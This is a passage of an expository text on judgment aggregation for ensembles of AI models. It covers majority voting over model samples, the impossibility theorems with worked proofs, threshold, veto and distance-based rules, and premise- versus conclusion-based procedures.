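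Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, investigated whether reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. Users can switch the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode on or off, so Althoubi could compare answers with and without reasoning from the same model. Althoubi ran two sizes of Qwen3 on five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem, and calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons, typically by about 13 percentage points. On one set of maths problems, it rose from 38 to 51 per cent for the smaller model. The probability also rose in all nine comparisons limited to problems that both modes often got wrong, so the increase does not merely reflect the harder problems that remain when a model improves.

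This weakens the assumption that mistakes scatter across different answers, but Althoubi does not claim that voting becomes measurably less useful overall. Reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct, from 37 to 14 per cent on average. On the maths set, voting removed about a quarter of single-sample errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Agreement among samples still helped indicate whether an answer was correct, though it could not distinguish a shared mistake from a shared insight.

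Althoubi tried giving more weight to confident samples, but none of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark was significantly better than a plain vote. The benchmarks had at most 500 problems each, so Althoubi could have missed a gain as small as the one Sakai and colleagues found. A panel of different models might spread the errors out more if the models make different mistakes.

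Althoubi's problems were not linked to one another, so the study does not show how reasoning affects discursive dilemmas. Reasoning may make them rarer by sorting the samples into large groups whose members agree, like those in Kopecky and Betz's simulations.

Changing the context can expose some errors that repeated sampling misses. Wu and colleagues put an irrelevant sentence on the same general topic before each question and measured how much the model's answers changed. On simple arithmetic problems, a correct answer scored as more stable than an incorrect one 92 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for agreement among ordinary samples. On school-level statistics questions, the figures were 60 and 58 per cent, so stability was only slightly better than chance at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

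## The impossibility theorems

Since 2002, researchers have proved a series of theorems that rule out most attempts to fix a panel's contradictory majority verdicts by changing the formula, such as using a two-thirds threshold or giving the best model extra weight. The theorems cover every possible propositionwise rule.

### Seven conditions

Each theorem combines some of the conditions below. *F* is the aggregation rule, *P* and *P*′ are profiles, *F*(*P*) is the group's judgment set for profile *P*, and "*p* ∈ *F*(*P*)" means that the group accepts *p*.

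| Condition | Formal statement |
|---|---|
| Universal domain | *F*(*P*) exists for every profile *P* of consistent and complete judgment sets. |
| Collective rationality | *F*(*P*) is always consistent and complete. |
| Independence | If the same members accept *p* in *P* and in *P*′, then *p* ∈ *F*(*P*) if and only if *p* ∈ *F*(*P*′). |
| Systematicity | If the members who accept *p* in *P* are the members who accept *q* in *P*′, then *p* ∈ *F*(*P*) if and only if *q* ∈ *F*(*P*′). |
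| Anonymity | If *P*′ contains the same judgment sets as *P* in a different order, then *F*(*P*) = *F*(*P*′). |
| Monotonicity | If *p* ∈ *F*(*P*), and *P*′ differs from *P* only in that one member who rejected *p* now has a judgment set that accepts it, then *p* ∈ *F*(*P*′). |
| Unanimity preservation | If every member has the judgment set *J*, then *F*(*P*) = *J*. |

For an AI committee, universal domain means that the aggregation program returns a result for every combination of answers the models might give. A panel that passes difficult splits to a human reviewer does not satisfy it. The condition covers only consistent and complete judgment sets, which language models often fail to supply. As List and Pettit point out, this restriction makes the theorems stronger, because a rule that fails on these inputs will also fail on any wider range that includes them. Collective rationality means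 that the committee answers every question and its answers are consistent with one another.

Independence lets the developer count the votes on each question with a separate script. In *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation* (2010), Nehring and Puppe defend it by arguing that yes-or-no votes are common in practice, that rules that satisfy independence need little information, and that the verdict on one question does not depend on which other questions the group considers or in what order. But the script for one question cannot use the answers to any other.

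Systematicity requires independence and also requires that the same standard apply to every proposition and to its negation. If a panel of three needs three votes to approve a reply but only one to block it, the panel satisfies independence but not systematicity. List and Pettit admit that systematicity is demanding.

Anonymity means that the result depends on the answers, not on which model gave them. It seems the only sensible choice for forty samples from one model, since nothing distinguishes them. A developer combining three different models, however, might prefer to weight them by their past accuracy.

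Monotonicity means that extra support for a proposition never causes the committee to reject it. Unanimity preservation means that if all the models give identical answers to the whole list of questions, the committee gives those answers too. It allows the committee to overrule a unanimous answer to one question if the models disagree on others. In List and Pettit's example of the electrocution risk, all three workers oppose giving up the pay rise, but the premise-based procedure accepts the sacrifice. The procedure still satisfies unanimity preservation, because the workers disagree about the premises. If a rule also satisfies independence, the committee must accept any single proposition that every model accepts.

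### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit proved the first theorem in 2002. It states that no aggregation rule satisfies universal domain, collective rationality, systematicity and anonymity if the agenda contains two basic propositions *p* and *q* together with "*p* and *q*". It also holds if "*p* or *q*" or "if *p* then *q*" replaces "*p* and *q*". The theorem applies to the court's agenda, where liability (*r*) is the conjunction.

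The proof needs only one profile. With five judges, it looks like this:

| | *p* | *q* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 5 | no | no | no |

Three judges accept *p*, three accept *q* and three accept not-*r*. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the court must accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, it finds both premises true and the defendant not liable, which is inconsistent. If it accepts none, it must accept not-*p*, not-*q* and *r* by completeness, so it finds the defendant liable even though it finds neither an obligation nor an action.

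For larger odd numbers of judges, adding judges in pairs, one who accepts everything and one who rejects everything, keeps the three counts equal. With an even number of judges, some profile splits them equally on *r*. The court must then treat *r* and not-*r* alike, but it has to accept exactly one of them.

List reports a 2006 theorem by Pauly and van Hees, which shows that if anonymity is dropped, the only rules that satisfy the other three conditions on the same agendas are dictatorships. A dictatorship here is a rule under which the group's judgment set always equals that of one particular member. In an AI committee, this means that one model determines every result and the developer pays to run other models that have no effect on it.

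### Which agendas are affected

Later theorems use three properties to identify exactly which agendas have this problem. The first, non-simplicity, determines whether majority voting can fail. An agenda is non-simple if it has a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions.

An agenda is even-number-negatable if it has a minimally inconsistent set that can be made consistent by negating an even number of its propositions. The court's agenda qualifies because {*p*, *q*, not-*r*} is minimally inconsistent, and negating *p* and *q* gives the consistent set {not-*p*, not-*q*, not-*r*}, the view of a judge who rejects all three propositions.

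A standard example of an agenda that fails the test is *p*, *q* and "*p* if and only if *q*". A panel might judge whether each of two invoices is fraudulent and whether the two have the same status. A consistent member says yes to either one or all three of these questions. Every minimally inconsistent set of three answers has an even number of yes answers, and reversing two answers leaves that number even, so the set stays inconsistent. Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, show that an agenda fails the test only if all its logical restrictions concern whether some number of yes answers is odd or even.

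The third property, total blockedness, comes from a 2002 manuscript by Nehring and Puppe. An agenda is totally blocked if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition to every other. A proposition *s* conditionally entails *t* if *s* and a possibly empty set of other propositions on the agenda together entail *t*, where that set is consistent with *s* and also consistent with not-*t*.

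Dokow and Holzman list all ten conditional entailments on the court's agenda:

| Proposition | Conditionally entails | With the help of |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | *p* | nothing |
| *r* | *q* | nothing |
| not-*p* | not-*r* | nothing |
| not-*q* | not-*r* | nothing |
| *p* | *r* | *q* |
| *q* | *r* | *p* |
| *p* | not-*q* | not-*r* |
| *q* | not-*p* | not-*r* |
| not-*r* | not-*p* | *q* |
| not-*r* | not-*q* | *p* |

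No entry leads from a negative proposition to a positive one, so no chain runs from not-*p* to *p*, and the court's agenda is therefore not totally blocked.

Four theorems use these properties, and all four assume universal domain and collective rationality. Nehring and Puppe proved the two that also require monotonicity. Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, and Dokow and Holzman proved the other two.

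| If the agenda is | and the rule satisfies | the rule must be | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| non-simple | systematicity, monotonicity | a dictatorship | Nehring and Puppe |
| non-simple and even-number-negatable | systematicity | a dictatorship or an inverse dictatorship | Dietrich and List |
| totally blocked | independence, monotonicity, unanimity preservation | a dictatorship | Nehring and Puppe |
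| totally blocked and even-number-negatable | independence, unanimity preservation | a dictatorship | Dokow and Holzman |

Under an inverse dictatorship, the group accepts the opposite of what one member accepts. This would not work for the court, because reversing the view "obligation but no action, so no liability" gives the inconsistent view "action but no obligation, yet liability". The theorems are exact, meaning that if an agenda lacks the properties in a theorem's row, other rules satisfy the same conditions for groups of three or more.

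The two theorems on systematicity apply to the court example and rule out weighted voting there. If a panel uses the same weights and threshold for every question, some profile of judgments will produce a contradiction or a tie, unless one model has more than half the total weight and is therefore a dictator.

The two theorems on independence do not apply to the court, because its agenda is not totally blocked. The court could accept each of *p*, *q* and *r* if all the judges accept it, and accept its negation otherwise. This rule always gives a consistent and complete result, since all the judges accept *r* exactly when they all accept both *p* and *q*. List and Pettit asked whether their theorem would still hold if a rule could treat propositions of different logical form differently, and this rule shows that it does not hold on the court's agenda.

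Unanimity is also the only monotone rule of its kind. Suppose the court has *n* judges, treats them equally, and requires *i* votes for *p*, *j* for *q* and *k* for *r*. Since *r* must never pass when *p* fails, *k* ≥ *i*. Since *r* must pass whenever both premises do, and as few as *i* + *j* − *n* judges may accept both, *i* + *j* − *n* ≥ *k*. Together these inequalities give *j* = *n*. Swapping the premises gives *i* = *n*, so *k* = *n*. Any threshold short of unanimity, such as two-thirds, therefore fails.

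Even this escape fails if the judges also vote on the legal rule that links the three questions. Grossi and Pigozzi, in *Judgment Aggregation*, note that the agenda is then totally blocked. Suppose one judge accepts both premises but rejects liability and the legal rule, while the others reject both premises and liability but accept the rule. If each proposition needs unanimous support, the court rejects all four. Under the rule, there is liability if and only if both premises hold. This condition is met when there was no obligation, no action and no liability, so the court cannot consistently reject the rule along with the other three propositions.

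Mongin's complaint that the legal rule should not be on the agenda therefore matters in practice. If the rule is fixed, a court can count votes separately on each question without a dictator, as long as it gives every judge a veto. When the judges also vote on the rule, a court that respects unanimity can count votes this way only if one judge is a dictator.

These are the results for five small agendas:

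| Agenda | Non-simple | Even-number-negatable | Totally blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost above £1 million, £2 million, £3 million | no | yes | no |
| *p*, *q* and *r*, with the legal rule fixed | yes | yes | no |
| *p*, *q* and "*p* if and only if *q*" | yes | no | yes |
| *p*, *q*, *r* and the legal rule itself | yes | yes | yes |
| Pairwise comparisons of three options | yes | yes | yes |

The invoice agenda, in the third row, allows a strange non-dictatorial rule in which a panel of three accepts a proposition if an odd number of members accept it. Each member accepts an odd number of propositions, so the total number of yes votes is odd. An odd number of propositions must therefore pass, which makes the result consistent. But a proposition passes with one vote, fails with two and passes again with three. Dokow and Holzman call this alternative to dictatorship "narrow and unattractive",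 and requiring monotonicity excludes it.

### The proof by winning coalitions

List gives a proof of the theorem in the last row of the table of results. The proof applies to any agenda that is totally blocked and even-number-negatable, but it is easier to follow with a specific agenda. Suppose a committee of models ranks three draft answers, *x*, *y* and *z*, without ties, using a rule that satisfies universal domain, collective rationality, independence and unanimity preservation.

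A coalition is any set of committee members. It is winning for a proposition if the committee accepts the proposition whenever everyone in the coalition accepts it and everyone else rejects it. Under independence, one example of this is enough to show that the coalition is winning, because judgments on other propositions don't affect the result.

Step 1: winning coalitions carry over along conditional entailments. Suppose coalition *C* is winning for "*x* over *y*". By universal domain, the rule must handle this profile:

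| | *x* over *y* | *y* over *z* | *x* over *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of *C* | yes | yes | yes |
| Everyone else | no | yes | no |
| Committee | yes | yes | yes |

The committee accepts "*x* over *y*" because *C* is winning for it, and "*y* over *z*" because everyone does. To be consistent, it must also accept "*x* over *z*". Only the members of *C* accept that proposition, so *C* is winning for it too.

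Step 2: the winning coalitions are the same for every proposition. The argument in Step 1 works for each row of this table:

| A coalition that is winning for | is also winning for | if everyone accepts |
|---|---|---|
| *x* over *y* | *x* over *z* | *y* over *z* |
| *x* over *z* | *y* over *z* | *y* over *x* |
| *y* over *z* | *y* over *x* | *z* over *x* |
| *y* over *x* | *z* over *x* | *z* over *y* |
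| *z* over *x* | *z* over *y* | *x* over *y* |
| *z* over *y* | *x* over *y* | *x* over *z* |

The chain passes through all six propositions and returns to its start, so a coalition that is winning for one proposition is winning for all six. Total blockedness guarantees such chains on other agendas.

Step 3: adding members to a winning coalition gives another winning coalition. Let *C* be winning, and add some members to it.

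| | *x* over *y* | *z* over *x* | *z* over *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of *C* | yes | yes | yes |
| Added members | no | yes | yes |
| Everyone else | no | yes | no |
| Committee | yes | yes | yes |

The committee accepts "*x* over *y*" because *C* supports it, and "*z* over *x*" because all members support it, so it must accept "*z* over *y*". The supporters of "*z* over *y*" are the enlarged coalition, so that coalition is winning. The added members rank the options *z*, *y*, *x*. On other agendas, even-number-negatability ensures that the added members can take a consistent position.

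Step 4: the members that two winning coalitions have in common also form a winning coalition. Let *C* and *D* be winning.

| | *x* over *y* | *y* over *z* | *x* over *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of both *C* and *D* | yes | yes | yes |
| Members of *C* only | yes | no | no |
| Everyone outside *C* | no | yes | no |
| Committee | yes | yes | yes |

The supporters of "*x* over *y*" are exactly the members of *C*. The supporters of "*y* over *z*" include all of *D*, so by Step 3 they are a winning coalition. The committee must then accept "*x* over *z*", which only members who belong to both coalitions accept. The answers follow the same pattern as the three judges' answers in the contract case, and the three rankings are those of Condorcet's cycle. This step needs only a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions, which every totally blocked agenda has.

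Step 5 shows that one member is a dictator. Applying Step 4 repeatedly shows that the members common to all winning coalitions form a winning coalition. This coalition cannot be empty, because the committee would then accept a proposition that everyone rejects. It therefore has at least one member, *m*.

| | Any proposition | Its negation |
|---|---|---|
| Member *m* | yes | no |
| Everyone else | no | yes |
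| Committee | yes | no |

The committee must accept either the proposition or its negation, so either *m* alone or the coalition of everyone else is winning. Every winning coalition includes *m*, so *m* alone must be the winning one. By Step 3, every coalition that includes *m* is then also winning, so the committee always agrees with *m*.

The structure of the proof explains the differences among the four theorems. Step 3 follows immediately from monotonicity, so the agenda does not have to be even-number-negatable. Step 2 follows immediately from systematicity, so the agenda does not have to be totally blocked.

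### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem, the best-known result in voting theory, concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Arrow required a rule to accept every combination of rankings, produce a proper ranking, rank any two options using only the members' rankings of those two, and rank *x* above *y* if everyone does. He proved that only a dictatorship meets all these requirements.

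For rankings without ties, Arrow's requirements are universal domain, collective rationality, independence and unanimity preservation applied to pairwise comparisons. The five steps above therefore prove his theorem for three options. Dietrich and List show that the agenda remains totally blocked and even-number-negatable with more options, so the theorem holds for those cases too. They conclude that preference aggregation is a special case of judgment aggregation. The reverse is doubtful, because treating judgment sets as the options would require each member to rank every possible judgment set, not just report one.

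Arrow's original theorem also allows ties. *Aggregation of binary evaluations with abstentions* (Dokow and Holzman, 2010) covers this case by letting members and the group leave some questions open. The agendas that previously led to a dictatorship then lead to an oligarchy, in which a fixed subgroup holds power.

Whether an impossibility result applies can depend on how a committee divides a subject into yes-or-no questions. Nehring and Puppe show this with rankings that may include ties. Members can be asked about sets of options instead of pairs. For each set, they say whether it consists of an option and everything ranked level with or below it. Someone who ranks *x* above *y* and *y* above *z* says yes to {*z*}, to {*y*, *z*} and to the full set.

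Two such sets can belong to the same ranking only if one contains the other. Because this is the only restriction, every minimally inconsistent set is a pair, so majority voting is always consistent. On Condorcet's three rankings, only the full set gets a majority, and the group declares a three-way tie. However, the group's comparison of *x* and *y* now depends on more than how the members compare those two. Nehring and Puppe leave the reader to decide whether this approach solves Arrow's problem.

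### Judgments about what must be true

Nagai and Ono (2026), in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, ask whether dictatorship still follows when the agenda contains only judgments about what must or may be the case, with no plain statements of fact. In their models, possible situations form a ring, and each proposition on the agenda amounts to the claim that *p* holds throughout some part of the ring. The propositions are logically connected because these parts overlap. For example, if *p* holds at points 1 to 4 and at points 4 to 7, it must hold at points 2 to 5, although neither claim alone entails this.

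Nagai and Ono validly prove that only dictatorships are possible here, but they assume that the rule treats a proposition and its negation alike, which is a stronger condition than independence. Without that assumption, the veto rule that works for the court also works here. If the committee accepts each claim only when every member does, its verdicts are always consistent, because they describe a ring on which *p* holds at exactly the points where every member's judgments place it. So Nagai and Ono's remark that independent aggregation fails in this setting is too strong.

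### Guarantees and frequencies

The theorems concern what a rule can guarantee for all profiles. A rule violates collective rationality if it gives an inconsistent result for even one profile, however unlikely, so the theorems do not show how often a committee will contradict itself.

The theorems also don't address accuracy. A dictatorship is always consistent, but the dictator may be wrong, and a committee with occasional contradictions may be right more often than any of its members. If one model is much better than the others, it may be sensible to let it decide everything, but then there is little reason to run a committee.

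Dietrich and List think the theorems matter mainly because they show which conditions a group has to relax. Some AI systems already drop independence. For example, a developer might give all the members' answers to another language model and ask it for a final set of judgments. That model can consider how the questions are connected, so the theorems do not apply to it, but whether the final judgments are consistent then depends on that one model.

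## Rules that keep collective verdicts consistent

A committee that wants consistent verdicts from every profile has to give something up. It can leave some questions open, stop counting each question separately, or give some members more weight than others. (It can also hope that its members' views never form a troublesome pattern, which deliberation may make more likely.)

### Higher thresholds

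The simplest change is to accept a proposition only if the share of members who accept it reaches a high threshold. If neither a proposition nor its negation reaches the threshold, the group takes no view. Let *k* be the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set on the agenda. As List explains, any threshold above (*k* − 1)/*k* guarantees consistency.

To see why, suppose the group accepts every proposition in some minimally inconsistent set, which has at most *k* propositions. More than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members accept each one, so fewer than 1/*k* do not. Even if no member dissents on more than one proposition, the dissenters make up less than the whole group. At least one member therefore accepts every proposition in the set, which is impossible if all members are consistent.

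For the court, *k* is 3, so the threshold must be above two-thirds. Exactly two-thirds is too low, because *p*, *q* and not-*r* each have two votes out of three. A court of three would therefore need unanimity and would accept nothing in the standard case. The hundred readings of the contract would also produce no verdict, because a proposition would need 67 votes and none has more than 65. A committee that judges ten premises and their conjunction would need more than ten-elevenths, or about 91 per cent.

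No threshold short of unanimity worked for the court in the previous section, but that court had to reject every proposition it did not accept. Here it may leave a proposition undecided. This creates a risk of stalemate, which List suggests might be acceptable to bodies with a strong culture of consensus, such as the UN Security Council.

A high threshold can also leave a court with no verdict on a conclusion that follows from premises it accepts. Suppose four of ten judges accept both premises, three accept only *p* and three accept only *q*. Seven accept each premise, which is above two-thirds, but only four accept liability and six reject it, neither of which is enough. The court therefore finds an obligation and a breach but has no view on liability. A program could infer liability from the premises without creating a contradiction, but the verdict on liability would then depend on votes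 on other questions, which violates independence.

If the group must accept every consequence of what it accepts, but votes are still counted separately on each question, most of the earlier problems return. If the court uses the same threshold for every proposition, the vote-counting argument in the previous section applies again, and only unanimity meets the requirement.

More generally, without completeness, the agendas that led to dictatorship allow only oligarchies, in which the group accepts exactly what every member of a fixed subgroup accepts. List notes that the first four steps of the earlier proof still work with minor adjustments. The fifth step used completeness to reduce the smallest winning coalition to one person, so that coalition can now be larger. If all members must count equally, they are all oligarchs, and the group needs unanimity to accept anything. If they need not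 count equally, a developer might run five models and report only what two trusted ones agree on, and the other three would have no influence.

### A veto among model judges

A high threshold lets a minority block a verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) measured the effect of a similar veto in a panel of three language models that checked factual claims against evidence. The models could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted, or was insufficient. Of the 285 claims tested, the benchmark labelled 150 as having conflicting evidence and 100 as having one-sided evidence.

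Under majority voting, the panel wrongly chose "supports" or "refutes" for 28 of the 150 conflicting claims. Xu had complete votes for 27 of these. All three judges made the same mistake on 14, and on the other 13 two judges outvoted a third who had declined to choose a side.

Xu then tried a rule under which a single vote for "conflicting" prevents the panel from choosing a side:

| | Majority vote | One-judge veto |
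|---|---|---|
| Conflicting claims labelled as conflicting | 77.3% | 89.3% |
| Conflicting claims given a one-sided verdict | 18.7% | 10.0% |
| One-sided claims judged correctly | 78.0% | 67.0% |

The veto looks better on this sample than it would on a typical one, because Xu deliberately included many conflicting claims. In the benchmark's development set, only 38 of 500 claims are conflicting and 427 are one-sided. If the same rates held, the veto would correctly label about five more conflicting claims and lose about 47 correct verdicts on one-sided ones. The veto could still be worthwhile if a confident wrong verdict does much more harm than an unnecessary verdict of "conflicting".

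No voting rule that respects unanimity can correct the 14 unanimous mistakes. The panel used older models, but four newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, also made this mistake when tested individually. They chose a side on 21 to 48 per cent of the conflicting claims, even though the prompt warned against it. These figures rely on the benchmark's labels, which Xu did not have people recheck.

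### The nearest consistent verdict

Distance-based rules answer every question and can treat all members equally, but they give up independence. The usual version considers every judgment set that is consistent and complete, counts the propositions on which it differs from each member's set, and chooses the one with the fewest disagreements in total. The number of disagreements between two sets is their Hamming distance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the rule to the court:

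| Possible verdict | Distance from Judge 1 | Distance from Judge 2 | Distance from Judge 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p*, *q*, *r* | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| *p*, not-*q*, not-*r* | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| not-*p*, *q*, not-*r* | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| not-*p*, not-*q*, not-*r* | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The contradictory majority verdict would score 3, but it isn't eligible. Reversing the majority's verdict on any question adds the margin of that vote to the score. All three margins here are one vote, so reversing one verdict gives a total of 4. The last row reverses two, which gives 5.

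The rule therefore returns the three judges' opinions, and the court must still choose among them. A presumption in favour of the defendant would remove the first row, but the remaining two disagree about why the defendant is not liable. The court could let its senior judge choose, which gives that judge extra weight. It could also draw lots, but then the same opinions could lead to different verdicts on different days.

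Ties are less likely with more members. For the hundred readings of the contract, the totals in the same order are 130, 140, 140 and 170. The first total is the lowest, so the defendant is liable. The rule overturns the 60–40 majority against liability because the majority for each premise is larger, at 65–35.

These totals depend only on the number of votes for each proposition, so a developer who kept only the vote counts could still use the rule. It also works when some members contradict themselves, as language models often do. The rule counts their votes but never selects a contradictory set of judgments.

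Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2014), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, note that the distance-based rule agrees with majority voting whenever the majority verdicts are consistent. Choosing the most common judgment set can contradict the majority even then. In the earlier example, it rejected *p* although 66 of the 100 samples accepted it, whereas the distance-based rule follows the majority and accepts only *p*.

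The choice of distance can determine the verdict. Judges 1 and 2 disagree about the action and therefore about liability, so the Hamming distance counts what is arguably one disagreement as two. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an alternative by Duddy and Piggins, which counts the fewest steps needed to get from one set of judgments to the other while keeping the judgments consistent at each step. Changing one's mind about the action, and therefore about liability, counts as one step. With this distance, the totals in the table become 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the court finds the defendant liable. On this agenda, the alternative amounts to counting only disagreements about the premises, so it gives the same result as the premise-based procedure.

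Distance-based rules came to judgment aggregation from belief merging, a branch of computer science that studies how to combine conflicting information. Belief merging has no fixed agenda and lets agents leave questions open, so it suits a pipeline of specialists better than voting does. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2017), in *An Introduction to Belief Merging and its Links with Judgment Aggregation*, give an example with three agents. One believes *a* and "if *b* then *c*", another believes *a* and *b*, and the third believes not-*a*. They conflict only over *a*, so the group can keep *b* and "if *b* then *c*" and infer *c*, which no agent could infer alone.

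Some merging methods try to spread disagreement evenly. In another example from Everaere and colleagues, one possible result is at distances of 3, 0 and 0 from the three agents, and another is at distances of 2, 0 and 1. Adding the distances makes the results equally good, while adding their squares favours the second, which has the lower total (5 rather than 9). Sharing disappointment fairly makes sense when friends choose a present, but it is harder to see why a developer who wants the right answer should care whether one model is overruled on every point.

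The main practical difficulty is computation. The court has four eligible verdicts, but twenty unconnected premises already allow more than a million. Endriss and colleagues show how to find the best verdict by repeatedly checking whether any consistent set has a total distance of at most some number, halving the range each time. But each check can be very hard, and they prove that the whole task is among the hardest problems solvable in this way. No known method is fast in every case. By contrast, threshold rules and the standard premise-based procedure need little more than counting. The difficulty shouldn't matter for a panel with a handful of questions, and for larger agendas Endriss and colleagues show how to translate the problem into a form that standard optimisation software can handle.

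When the agenda consists of pairwise comparisons, this is the Kemeny rule, known in voting theory since 1959. *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* (2016) also uses that name for the general rule. The average-voter rule, a variant that needs less computation, picks the judgment set closest to all the others from among those that members submitted.

### One model that decides

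A model that reads all the answers and writes the verdict is usually not a dictator in the formal sense. It is a dictator only if it is also a member of the ensemble, with its own judgment set, and always returns that set regardless of the other members' judgments.

If the model adopts different members' answers in different cases, depending on all the members' answers, it is using the whole profile. The average-voter rule also does this, since it always returns some member's opinion but no particular member's opinion is guaranteed to be chosen.

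The deciding model may also have no judgment set in the profile. If it decides the case without using the members' answers, no member is a dictator, because no member has any influence. For a given case, the procedure is then what List calls a constant rule, which gives the same verdict for every profile. A developer can check for this by changing the members' answers, keeping the case file the same, and seeing whether the verdict changes.

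A deciding model may not follow any aggregation rule, because its verdict may vary between runs or depend on the order of the answers and the quality of the reasons.

*Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality* argues that a group's beliefs should depend on the group's evidence rather than on its members' beliefs, which would avoid the impossibility theorems. On this view, a deciding model should use the members' answers to find evidence instead of counting them as votes. This approach is attractive when the model can check the evidence itself, but it helps less when the members have expertise the model lacks, because their opinions may then be the best evidence it has.

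### Living with inconsistency

Perhaps a group doesn't always need to be consistent. In the preface paradox, someone who has written a long book may have good reason to believe each statement in it and also to believe that it contains a mistake somewhere. These beliefs cannot all be true, but giving up any of them seems unreasonable.

Briggs, Cariani and colleagues (2014), in *Individual Coherence and Group Coherence*, therefore replace consistency with a weaker requirement. A judgment set fails it if some rival set would contain no more mistakes in any possible situation, and fewer in at least one. The table shows the number of mistakes in several possible verdicts by the court:

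| Verdict | *p* and *q* true | Only *p* true | Only *q* true | Neither true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p*, *q*, not-*r* (majority) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| *p*, *q*, *r* | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| *p*, not-*q*, not-*r* | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| not-*p*, *q*, not-*r* | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| not-*p*, not-*q*, not-*r* | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| not-*p*, not-*q*, *r* | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The majority verdict is certain to contain a mistake, but it passes because every rival does worse in at least one situation. The last verdict fails because the verdict *p*, not-*q*, not-*r* is never worse and is better when only *p* is true.

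If every member of an ensemble is consistent, no other set of verdicts can make as few mistakes as the majority's, or fewer, in every possible situation. This is because the vote shares obey the probability axioms, and each proposition the majority accepts has a share above one half. If those shares were the true probabilities, reversing any majority verdict would increase the expected number of mistakes, so the changed verdicts must make more mistakes in at least one situation.

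This is somewhat useful to a panel that produces a long list of findings for a human reader, but less useful to a court, which must still decide whether the defendant pays, or to a program that acts on whatever it can deduce from the findings.

The weaker requirement also doesn't remove the problem entirely, because Briggs and colleagues prove a new impossibility theorem showing that more complex versions of the paradox can still arise. This can happen when the members themselves meet only the weaker requirement. Suppose five models are told that exactly two of five invoices are fraudulent, but each model flags three: 1, 2 and 3; 2, 3 and 4; 3, 4 and 5; 4, 5 and 1; or 5, 1 and 2. Each model is inconsistent but meets the weaker requirement, since it could reasonably assign each invoice it flagged a two-thirds chance of being fraudulent if it assigned the other two no chance. Every invoice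 gets three votes out of five, so the panel declares all of them fraudulent. That verdict contains three mistakes whichever two invoices are fraudulent, while clearing all five would contain only two.

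## Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

In the contract case, the court could avoid contradicting itself by voting on the premises and deducing whether the defendant is liable (the premise-based procedure) or by voting on liability alone (the conclusion-based procedure). On other agendas, someone must choose which propositions count as premises before the group can use the premise-based procedure. The group then accepts the majority verdicts on those premises and whatever logically follows from them.

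According to List, the premise-based procedure always gives consistent verdicts if the premises are logically independent, meaning that any combination of yes and no answers to them could be true. The verdicts are also complete if every such combination settles all the other propositions on the agenda. The court meets both conditions, since the obligation and the action can each hold without the other, and together they settle liability.

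The panel that judged two invoices shows how a poor choice of premises can lead to a contradiction. Suppose it treats all three of its questions as premises: whether invoice 1 is fraudulent, whether invoice 2 is, and whether they have the same status. One member thinks only invoice 1 is fraudulent, another thinks only invoice 2 is, and the third thinks neither is. The panel then finds, by two votes to one each time, that neither invoice is fraudulent but that they differ in status. It should instead vote on any two of the questions and deduce the answer to the third.

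The government that discussed health spending could end up with no verdict on it. Its premises are that it can afford a deficit and that, if it can, it should spend more on health care. If a majority rejects the first premise and accepts the second, nothing follows about health spending. List describes a more general procedure, the sequential priority rule, that fills such gaps. The group considers the propositions in a fixed order, adopts whatever its earlier verdicts imply, and votes only on propositions those verdicts don't settle.

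The order of voting can change the result. With the opinions in the earlier table, a government that votes first on the two premises increases health spending. If it votes first on health spending and then on the deficit, it rejects the spending and must also reject the conditional, which two-thirds of its members accept.

### Three members who are right 65 per cent of the time

Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, used Condorcet's jury theorem to find out which procedure is right more often. Their shorter paper, *Democracy and Argument*, gives the example of a university department voting on whether to give a lecturer a permanent post. The lecturer deserves it only if both their teaching and their research are good enough. All members have the same chance of judging each premise correctly. Members make mistakes independently of one another, and a member's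 mistake about teaching is unrelated to any mistake about research.

Suppose there are three members, each right about each premise with probability 0.65. The majority is right about the teaching when at least two members are, which has probability 0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35, or about 0.72. The same is true for the research. If the lecturer deserves the post, the premise-based procedure grants it when both majorities are right, which has probability 0.72 × 0.72, or about 0.52. Under the conclusion-based procedure, a member votes yes only if they accept both premises, which has probability 0.65 × 0.65, or about 0.42. The lecturer gets the post if at least two members vote yes, which has probability of about 0.38.

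If only the teaching is good enough, the premise-based procedure wrongly grants the post when the majority is right about the teaching and wrong about the research. The same method gives the other figures:

| Premises that are true | Premise-based vote accepts | Conclusion-based vote accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 52% | 38% |
| Exactly one | 20% | 13% |
| Neither | 8% | 4% |

The conclusion-based vote is lower in every row. If more than half the members accept both premises, then more than half accept each one, so a lecturer who wins the vote on the conclusion would also win the votes on the premises. But a lecturer can win both premise votes and still lose the vote on the conclusion. The conclusion-based procedure therefore accepts the conclusion less often, which makes it more reliable when the conclusion is false and less reliable when it is true.

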